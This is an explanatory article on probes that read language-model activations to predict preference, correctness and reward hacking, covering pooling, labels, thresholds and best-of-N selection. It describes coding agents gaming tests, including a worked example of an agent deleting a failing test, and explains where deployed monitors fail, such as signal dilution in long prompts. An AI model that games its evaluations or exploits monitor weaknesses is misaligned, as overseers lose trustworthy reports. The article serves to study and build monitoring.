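# Probing language models for reward-relevant signals in monitoring, auditing and training

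## What a reward probe is and what it can be asked to predict

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of internal numbers. A probe is a small, separate predictor that takes those numbers as input and returns a score for some property of the text or of what the model is about to do. A reward probe scores something related to success or approval, such as which of two answers people would prefer, whether an answer will turn out to be correct, what the model would pick if it had to choose, or whether it is cheating on the test that grades it. Researchers use reward probes to monitor models, to find out what training has taught them, and to train them further.

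Two confusions are common in work on reward probes. One is treating "reward" and "preference" as names for a single target, when they cover several that can conflict. The other is assuming that if a number can be read from a model, the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Activations and linear probes

Today's language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers through which every token passes. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Layers pass information along through the residual stream, a running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) writes the rule as r ← r + Ph, where r is the stream at one token's position, h is the output of a component of the layer, and P is a fixed matrix that converts h into the stream's format. Later layers read the updated r, and the model converts the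 final r into probabilities for the next token. A researcher who copies a token's stream at layer 20 therefore has a record of what the first 20 layers have passed on at that position.

A linear probe is about the simplest thing one can do with such a copy. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight of its own, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

To find w and b, a researcher runs the model over texts with known labels, such as whether people preferred a text or whether it failed its tests, saves the activations, and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability. The weights w can also be seen as a direction in the space of possible activations, with the score measuring how far along it an activation lies. This will matter later because activations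 can also be pushed along that direction.

The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to every layer of several networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers taking readings in many places at once. In ResNet-50, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information from a layer, which can improve with depth even though deeper layers cannot hold more information about the picture than the picture itself.

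So a probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, with its weights still random, and its layers already brought the probe's error down from 8% to 2%. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that all methods of this kind can pick up a quantity that has no effect on the output. For example, the activations of a model answering an angry email might reveal the sender's age, even if the reply would have been the same at any age.

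Some probes take their input from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a few active features out of many. These features are often easier to name than the raw numbers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a detector of this kind. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which such features did not consistently improve accuracy over plain linear baselines.

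Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives two cheating answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The cheating answer scores higher in five of the six cheating-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

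The measure ignores how rare the positives are, which matters in practice. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding model that takes shortcuts around its tests and found shortcuts in only 36 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%) under a neutral prompt. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless attempts, would raise about 40 false alarms on the rest. More than half of its alarms would then be false, even if it caught every shortcut.

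### Reward, and how training uses it

Reward is a number that measures how good an output was, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers. An evaluator scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. For code, the evaluator can be a set of tests. Most requests have no such check, so developers train a reward model to score answers as people would.

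Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. It starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person chose, and assumes that each answer has a hidden score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The chances and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither.

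A reward model is a proxy for what its developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward R*, which nobody can access, from the proxy R, which training maximises in its place. Reward hacking means earning R by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the intended task. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Coding agents may rewrite the tests or hard-code the expected outputs.

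The usual brake is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case how far the policy's choice of tokens has moved from that of a reference model, often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of drifting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Not everyone uses the brake, and *Gradient Regularization* lists recent systems whose developers left it out.

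Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training algorithm that recurs in work on probes. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a coding problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the attempt that passed gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If that attempt passed by deleting a test, GRPO will strongly encourage the policy to delete tests.

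### How a probe differs from a reward model

Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the activation at the last token into a single score. This layer computes w·h + b, just as a probe does. But training a reward model typically adjusts the whole network, so the activations can change to make the score easy to read off. A probe's training adjusts only w and b and leaves the activations as they are.

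One probe uses exactly the same formula as a reward model, but with the underlying network frozen. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) fitted a logistic regression to the difference between a model's activations on the chosen and rejected answers. The probe's prediction is σ(w·h_chosen − w·h_rejected), where r = w·h is the reward. The probe had 2,048 weights to fit, while the model it read had 2.6 billion. It predicted which answer people preferred in 61.5% of held-out pairs, where chance is 50%.

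A probe needs little extra computation because it can use activations that the monitored model computes anyway, whereas a separate reward model has to process every answer from start to finish. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them performed about as well as classifiers made by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Cyberattack requests are a much narrower target than human approval, so I would not expect a probe for approval to match prompted classifiers as closely. The saving is also smaller if a second copy of the model has to read the text again to produce the activations.

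### Two early attempts

The idea that a network might already contain a usable model of what people want predates the current wave of work. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained agents in a small grid world where pressing a button collects apples. If the agent takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. An electric fence scares the human off but reduces the agent's reward, so the agent does best by switching it on only when the human is about to get angry.

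The agent received no labels for the human's mood, but a small neural network trained on just 50 labelled examples could tell from the agent's last hidden layer whether the human was satisfied, with an AUROC of 0.93. A network working from the image of the game reached 0.80. For agents that lost nothing when the human took apples, a network reading their activations reached only 0.79, so the mood was easier to read when the agent's own reward depended on it. Wichers proposed using the extracted signal as a new reward and repeating the cycle, but left that experiment for later.

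Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for something similar in embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. Their data consisted of pairs of everyday scenarios, with labels from crowdworkers showing which was more pleasant (for example, eating a sour apple rather than a laundry pod). They took the single direction along which an OpenAI model's embeddings varied most, and used the labels only to decide which end was pleasant and where to put the cut-off. This method got 73.9% of the test comparisons right. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had trained on the full set of labels, got 74.6%.

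The result is striking but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset built to isolate pleasantness makes it somewhat easier for the method to find. The labels also reflect what crowdworkers thought a typical American would enjoy.

### Five targets

Predicting a simulated human's anger is different from predicting how pleasant a snack is. Current work uses at least five prediction targets that readers can easily confuse.

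The most familiar target is a human's preference between answers, which Kirin's probe predicts. The label comes from a person who compared two finished answers, and it reflects that person's taste as well as the answers' accuracy.

The chance that an answer will be correct involves no taste at all. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer s as

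V(s) = E[r | s]

where r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In other words, V(s) is the share of continuations from s that would end up right. The value belongs to a particular model, because a stronger one could rescue a draft that a weaker one cannot. The same half-page of reasoning can therefore have a different value once training has changed the policy.

Xu and colleagues treat the change in the model's chance of success as a separate target. They write it δ = γV(after the step) − V(before the step), where γ is a discount factor that Lambert says is nearly always 1 for language models. To get labels, they had the model finish its answer several times from each paragraph break and counted how often it succeeded. An answer can still have a high value after a bad step, as when the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6. δ also doesn't measure whether a step is valid, since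 a true but useless remark is valid but leaves the chance unchanged. Process reward models, which score reasoning step by step, usually learn validity, and Lambert notes that their labels don't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path.

A probe can also predict the model's revealed preferences, meaning what it picks when made to choose rather than what it says it likes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. They then fitted a utility to each task, a number such that differences between tasks predict the model's choices. The utilities don't depend on people's opinions of the results. The probe predicts each task's utility from the prompt, before the model writes anything.

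The last target is signs of reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues label an attempt positive if the final files show tampering with tests, hard-coded outputs, special cases for known inputs or another way of getting around the evaluation. They also tried a narrower label that counts only hacks that worked, meaning the attempt passes the tests the agent can see but fails a hidden set.

### One coding answer, five scores

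Suppose an agent has to repair a function so that it passes a visible test file, while hidden tests check whether the function works. The agent makes a sound plan, but then writes a loop with an off-by-one error, sees a test fail, and deletes the test. The visible file now passes and the agent stops. The figures below are invented but consistent with the definitions.

| After the agent has… | Chance of passing hidden tests | Change | Chance of passing visible tests | Change |
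|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketched the plan | 0.7 | | 0.8 | |
| written the faulty loop | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| deleted the failing test | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.5 |

The chance of passing the visible tests is higher throughout, because a later shortcut would also count as a pass. Deleting the test further lowers the chance of passing the hidden tests, since the agent will no longer go back and fix the loop, but it raises the chance of passing the visible tests more than any other step in the attempt. A probe for "success" therefore predicts either hidden-test or visible-test passes, depending on which tests its labels came from.

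A hacking detector should fire when the agent deletes the test but not when it writes the faulty loop, which does more damage to the answer but is an honest mistake. A person who compares the result with an honest reply reporting a failed test might well prefer the one that reports success, particularly if they don't open the test file. The model's utility for the task describes the request, so it is the same whatever the agent does. If the model reliably picks debugging over writing limericks, the utility is high for both honest and dishonest attempts.

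Small changes to the case can make other pairs of labels disagree. If a second visible test still fails after the deletion, the hack earns nothing, but Jiang and colleagues argue that a detector should count it, because training ought to discourage failed attempts too. They also found 150 attempts that took a shortcut but passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these added special cases for the visible inputs to a routine that already worked. A correctness probe should score these attempts as correct, and a hacking probe should flag them as hacks.

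### Reading a score and acting on it

Computing the probe's score, w·h + b, changes neither the model's weights nor its next token. Alain and Bengio insisted on this, and blocked any training signal from flowing back from their probes into the network. The comparison with a thermometer holds only while the probe has no effect on the model, and it fails as soon as somebody acts on the score.

The mildest way to act on a probe's output is to use it to select an answer, which changes what the user gets but not the model's weights. Xu and colleagues, for example, use predicted changes in the chance of success to guide a search through possible lines of reasoning. A probe can also block a model from carrying on, as in the set-up that Kramár and colleagues describe, where a score above a threshold triggers a countermeasure. Their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in its public Gemini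 service.

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction, such as a probe's w, to a model's activations while it is computing, to see whether its behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues did this to a model choosing between two tasks and shifted which one it chose. Steering is therefore a test as well as an intervention, because a changed choice shows that the direction can influence behaviour, which the probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

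Training is the most invasive use, because it changes the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues used their detector's score as a penalty in GRPO, so attempts that looked like shortcuts received less reward.

These uses place different requirements on a probe. For reading, its scores only need to correlate with the labels on the texts at hand. Selection is more demanding, because picking the top-scoring answer out of a hundred favours answers the probe overrates as well as good ones. Training shifts the policy towards whatever the probe scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved, and if the probe reads the policy's own activations, those shift too. An AUROC measured before training may therefore not hold for the trained model.

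## Building the probe: labels, layers and pooling

Fitting a weighted sum to labelled activations is routine, and the meaning of the resulting score depends more on the choices around the fit. The builder must choose which texts to collect, how to label them, which layer and tokens to read, and which of several fits to keep after comparing them on held-out texts. If the probe is meant to raise alarms, the builder must also choose a threshold score.

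### What the labels mark

A probe learns whatever separates the positive texts from the negative ones, whether or not the researcher intended it. Suppose every cheating answer in the training set came from a model fine-tuned to cheat, and every honest answer came from the original model. A probe could then score perfectly by telling the two models apart, but it would be useless for catching the original model when it cheats.

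Prompts can cause the same trouble. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model. In each training pair, the assistant's reply was the same true statement with its last five words cut off. Only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) differed, calling the assistant honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The probe read only the reply's tokens, because the system prompt would have revealed the label. But since the training data contain no lies, the label still records only which instruction the model received.

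Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on a test set with the same design, where the replies are again identical and only the system prompt differs. On Roleplaying, where the reply itself is either honest or a lie, the best probe reached 0.706. This suggests that the probes detected the instruction better than the lie. But Apollo Research, whose training design Bajwa and Poesio copied, got 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so labels of this kind may work better on larger models.

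One remedy is to include training examples on which the obvious shortcut fails. In Bajwa and Poesio's data for sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim), 29% of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that only detects agreement gets those wrong, though they did not check separately how their probes handled these cases. For *PoolBench*, a benchmark for reading concepts such as hedging from activations, Agarwal (2026) made some of the negatives by rewriting the positive passage without the telltale words. The two versions could differ by at most 25 tokens, since otherwise a probe might learn to measure length.

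It also matters who supplies the labels. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label short attack prompts and harmless security questions that look like attacks. Bajwa and Poesio tested their probe for high-stakes conversations against labels from GPT-4o, so their test scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. Editing a text can also make its label wrong. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini disguise attack prompts as stories, which could have removed the harm along with the obvious wording. They therefore counted a disguised attack only if a second model judged the reply to it at least as harmful as the reply that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original prompt. For reward hacking, labellers must also decide whether failed attempts count.

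Positive examples are often scarce. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and honesty using a few positive examples and up to thousands of negative ones. When there were very few positives, using many negatives worked better on average than discarding negatives to balance the classes.

### Text the model did not write

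Scarcity also leads researchers to use off-policy text. A transformer computes activations for any text it receives, so they can give it answers written by another model or a person in place of its own. But a model reading someone else's lie may not be in the same internal state as a model producing one.

Kirch and colleagues tested this in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2025) across eight behaviours, several models, and both linear and attention probes. The way researchers obtained the training responses could change a probe's accuracy considerably, but the size of the effect depended on the behaviour. Probes trained on off-policy text that generalised to tests where the model had an incentive to show the behaviour also tended to generalise to on-policy text. Kirch and colleagues therefore warned that probes for deception and for sandbagging (deliberately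 doing badly on a test) may fail in real monitoring when their training text is off-policy.

Training on text from a different domain hurt probes even more than training on off-policy text. Kirch and colleagues found that when on-policy text from the right domain isn't available, off-policy text from that domain gives a more reliable probe than on-policy text from another. By that rule, someone who wants to monitor a coding agent but has none of its coding sessions should train the probe on another model's coding sessions rather than on the agent's own casual conversations.

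A probe can perform poorly even on a domain that seems similar to the one it was trained on. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on the school word problems of GSM8K, even though the language model was the same. On-policy text also goes out of date once training changes the policy, so some researchers refit their probes as training proceeds.

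### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a quick probe at each one and comparing the results. Bajwa and Poesio compared layers using five-fold cross-validation on the training pairs. The best of the model's 32 layers was the 12th for deception, the 19th for sycophancy and the 20th for high stakes. They suggest that properties which require combining more information become readable in later layers. To spot sycophancy, for instance, the model has to compare the reply with the truth of the user's claim. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from only three behaviours in one model.

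The exact layer may not matter much. With Gilg and colleagues' preference probe, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2 of Gemma-3-27B, and it levelled off at a little over 0.8 between layers 26 and 35. Kramár and colleagues simply used a layer halfway through the model.

A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the probe's accuracy, because the best layer's lead is partly luck. The researcher has to choose the layer using training or validation data instead. Agarwal, comparing ways of combining tokens, also chose each model's layer using plain averaging, so that the choice would not favour whichever method eventually won.

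### From many tokens to one score

An answer of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations at the chosen layer, and the probe has to turn them into one number. This step is called pooling. We write h₁ to hₙ for the activations of the n tokens that the probe may read.

Last-token pooling uses only the final one:

score = w·hₙ + b

Probing a single position can work because each activation draws on all the tokens before it. But as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, the earlier context is compressed and filtered by the time it reaches that position, and pooling can recover signal that no single position keeps. When the model is about to use a judgement about the whole text, the last token is a good place to read it. Gilg and colleagues applied their probe at the marker that closes the user's turn, just before Gemma begins its reply, and this worked better than averaging over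 the tokens of the task.

Mean pooling averages the token scores:

score = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Every token has equal weight, so averaging dilutes a signal confined to a few tokens.

Attention pooling learns how much weight each token deserves. It has two sets of weights, q and v, and computes

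score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A token with a higher q·hⱼ gets more weight, and v determines what it contributes. This approach has more parameters to learn, and the weighting it learns on one kind of text may work poorly on another.

Maximum pooling takes the highest token score, maxⱼ(v·hⱼ). It can catch a single incriminating line, but one freak token is enough to raise a false alarm. (Some researchers instead take the maximum of each entry of the activation separately and then fit a probe to the result.)

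The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Whether a conversation has high stakes depends on the whole situation, and Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probes for this scored 0.774 with mean pooling, 0.755 with attention and about 0.69 with the last token. Their sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mostly in the final word, so the evidence was concentrated at the end. For these replies, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes scored lowest. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the rules on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. Using the last token worked best for environmental sentences, and taking the maximum worked best for social and governance sentences.

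Across 17 concepts and three models, Agarwal found that the choice of pooling rule made only a small difference on average. The best of 19 rules, which uses windows of tokens, scored 0.780, and the last token alone scored 0.764. The gap was 0.04 to 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty. Changing how the concept's direction was calculated made a difference of 0.15, so that choice mattered more than pooling. However, most of the passages were only 300 to 500 tokens long.

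A probe should be used with the same pooling rule it was fitted with. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. This did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The experiment did not include a probe trained with maximum pooling, so it provides little evidence against using maximum pooling in both training and deployment.

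### Long prompts and the Gemini study

The choice of pooling method is a refinement for short prompts, but it determines whether the probe works at all for long ones. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens that score +5 each, while harmless tokens score −1. The mean score is +2 in a 400-token prompt but −0.999 in a million-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

With attention, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If each attack token gets 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the short prompt scores almost +5. In the long prompt, the 999,800 harmless tokens still have more than twelve times the total weight of the attack, and the score drops to −0.56.

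Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem. Their training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed requests before, after or inside large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's alarm threshold using short prompts.

| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
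|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Moving average of linear scores, then the maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in training, maximum over single tokens in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts added to the training set | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last two columns need to be read together. Taking the maximum over single tokens missed no attacks but flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, because a longer text has more tokens that could score highly by chance. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, and tokens behave independently, a million-token prompt has a 63% chance of a false alarm. If the probe averages scores within short windows before taking the maximum, several neighbouring tokens have to score highly to trigger an alarm. Kramár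 and colleagues chose this windowed attention probe for their further experiments.

They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by repeated mutation and selection, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It rediscovered forms of maximum pooling and produced a probe that performed about as well as theirs.

Even with better pooling, the windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, a type with only 41 examples in the training set. It also missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, twice as many as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study covered only users' prompts, whereas a reward probe usually has to read the model's output. One deleted test in a long coding-agent session poses the same dilution problem.

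### Fitting the weights

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the scores match the labels less closely. The right loss depends on the kind of label.

For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression turns the score s into a probability p = σ(s) that the label is yes. The loss is −log p if the label is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For example, a score of 1.2 gives p = 0.77, and the loss is 0.26 if the label is yes and 1.46 if it is no.

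For graded scores such as utilities, ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ (uᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where uᵢ is the measured score of text i and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and it is there for a reason. Gilg and colleagues fitted their Gemma probe on 4,000 tasks, but an activation in that model has 5,376 entries. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually match every training score exactly, noise included. They picked α by its results on 1,000 further tasks, and the choice was forgiving: values of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544 gave correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862. Logistic probes usually carry the same penalty.

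For pairs, a probe can use the Bradley-Terry loss, as do the reward models that Lambert describes, with P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) for probe scores s_A and s_B. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted chance that people prefer A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. A fitting step moves w along h_A − h_B if the annotator chose A and the opposite way if the annotator chose B, and the step is larger when the probe gave that choice a lower probability. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, with a linear score, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two inputs. Kirin's preference probe uses this method.

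The formula assumes that each answer has one true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer and picks whichever then looks better. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Disagreement is therefore treated as noise around a single scale. If half the annotators want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted scores for short and long answers will tend to be about equal, which hides the split.

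Reward models also have far fewer comparisons per item than the competitions where the Bradley-Terry method is normally used. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 chatbots in which each was compared over 26,000 times on average, whereas a typical answer in preference data is compared once. The fit works only because answers with similar inputs share information through w, which also lets the probe score answers that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is not essential, since picking good answers only requires ranking them correctly. They propose an ordinary classifier that learns to label single answers as winners or losers.

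The probe need not be linear. The attention probes of Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network. This is acceptable for a detector, which is judged by its accuracy on new data. But a powerful probe is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the probe might compute the answer itself.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a second reason to prefer simple probes. They prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix. Any linear probe on the first model has an exact linear counterpart on the second, so the information linear probes can extract does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But the penalty on large weights does, so it is common to rescale every entry of the activation to the same spread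 before fitting.

### Held-out data and leakage

A sound set-up uses three separate groups of texts: one to fit the probe's weights, one to choose between versions of the probe, and one to test the final version's accuracy. Leakage occurs when information about the test texts influences the fitting or the choice between versions.

A dataset might contain 200 coding problems with 20 attempts at each, labelled by whether the attempt passed. If a researcher splits the 4,000 attempts at random, nearly every problem will appear in both the training and test sets. Almost every attempt at the hardest problems fails, so a probe can score well on the test set by recognising the problem. Splitting by prompt, with all attempts at a problem in the same set, removes this advantage. Both members of a pair should also stay in the same set, and Bajwa and Poesio kept them together in cross-validation.

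Related texts can be hard to spot. Kramár and colleagues built 2,147 long attack prompts around short requests, then found that 1,711 of them contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. They removed these, which left 436. Agarwal removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of whole passages, which catches exact copies but would miss a request inside a million tokens of code.

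Measured scores can also leak information between training and test tasks. A task's utility comes from choices between it and other tasks, so errors in one measurement run can affect many tasks' utilities at once. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on separate tasks whose utilities came from an independent run.

Even with a clean split, held-out results are weak evidence of how a probe will perform on other kinds of text. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes all scored 0.20 to 0.28 AUROC lower on real conversations than on held-out synthetic prompts. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who created the training set, got about 0.96 on the same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely explanation for their lower results, but they also quote a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same probe improved only from 0.887 to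 0.916 when model size increased from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Other differences, such as Bajwa and Poesio's smaller sample of the training data, probably contributed.

Developers can also use the validation texts to choose among several fits of the same probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the fit with the lowest validation error. This typically cut test error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with a middling starting point. By comparison, the gap in test error between the mean-pooled linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points.

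### Setting the threshold

A probe that raises alarms needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't require, and choosing one means deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates on the validation sets, with weights of 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. The first weight is the largest because attacks are rare and flagging innocent users' requests is harmful at scale.

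The results depend heavily on these weights. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 5, the windowed attention probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones. With a weight of 1, it flagged 0.2% of those prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones. A claim that a probe catches 97% of attacks is incomplete without the probe's false-positive rate.

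A cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone classifies prompts that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a slower, more expensive model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### What a probe costs

At two bytes per number, a Gemma-3-27B activation from one layer takes up about 11 kilobytes. Saving one token's activation from each of 4,000 prompts therefore takes 43 megabytes, while saving every token's from a single million-token prompt takes nearly 11 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk when a probe reads one layer, so that researchers can try many designs without running the language model again. Adding long prompts to the training set increased the resources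 needed for training 22-fold, so they looked for pooling rules that work on long texts after training on short ones.

Collecting labels can take more resources than the computing. Expert judgements take skilled people's time, and finding out whether a half-written answer will succeed requires running the model repeatedly to finish it.

Running the finished probe takes little compute. A linear probe on Gemma-3-27B needs 5,376 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 27 billion. Kramár and colleagues show that two running totals are enough to compute attention pooling, even though each new token changes all the weights. For each new token, the monitor adds exp(q·h)(v·h) to one total and exp(q·h) to the other, and the score is the first total divided by the second. For max pooling, the monitor only has to store the highest value so far. This maximum can never fall as the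 text goes on, so an alarm stays on once triggered, whereas a mean or attention score can drop back below the threshold.

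## Predicting which answer is better

A language model that samples its tokens at random gives different answers to the same question, and some are better than others. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, but a probe can score the answers with almost no extra compute by reusing the activations the model produced while writing them.

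A scorer can only choose from the N answers it is given. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, at least one of four attempts is right 76% of the time. With four answers, a perfect scorer would therefore reach 76% accuracy, while picking at random would stay at 30%. The closer a probe gets to 76%, the better it ranks answers.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, tried this on short programming problems. They had Code-LLaMA-7B, an open coding model, write programs for 464 training problems, and labelled each program by whether it passed all its tests. They then fitted a linear probe with 4,096 weights, which took a few seconds. On new problems the model wrote 48 programs each, and the probe's scores Q₁ to Q₄₈ set the chance of keeping each one:

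P(keep answer i) = exp(Qᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/β)

A smaller β favours the top score more strongly. With β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, three answers with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 have about a 71%, 26% and 4% chance of being chosen. They proved that as the number of samples grows, this rule approaches the policy that maximises the average probe score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same kind of objective, but this method leaves the model's weights fixed.

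Using the probe to choose among programs raised the share of test problems solved from 0.29, with a single sample, to 0.46. A reward model fine-tuned from the same network reached 0.34 when it chose among 48 programs, and fine-tuning the coding model on its own successful programs gave 0.42. At least one of the 48 programs was right for 76% of the problems, so the probe still failed to pick a correct program for many problems that had one. The probe helped GPT-3.5, a stronger model, less, raising its score from 0.65 to 0.69, though there it had to read another model's activations.

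The gain depended heavily on the loss used to train the probe. Probes trained with squared error or ordinary logistic regression scored 0.38 and 0.40, hardly better than the 0.38 that Code-LLaMA gets without a probe by always writing its most likely next token. The probe that scored 0.46 was trained with a loss that compares several programs for the same problem and is lower when the correct ones have a higher chance of selection. The other two losses treat every program separately, so a probe can reduce them by learning which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same problem.

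A probe can have a high AUROC despite this failure. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of answers to an easy question, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. A probe that scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard one 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, yet it cannot rank any two answers to the same question. For best-of-N, the relevant measure is the accuracy of the selected answers.

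### Reading every token and every layer

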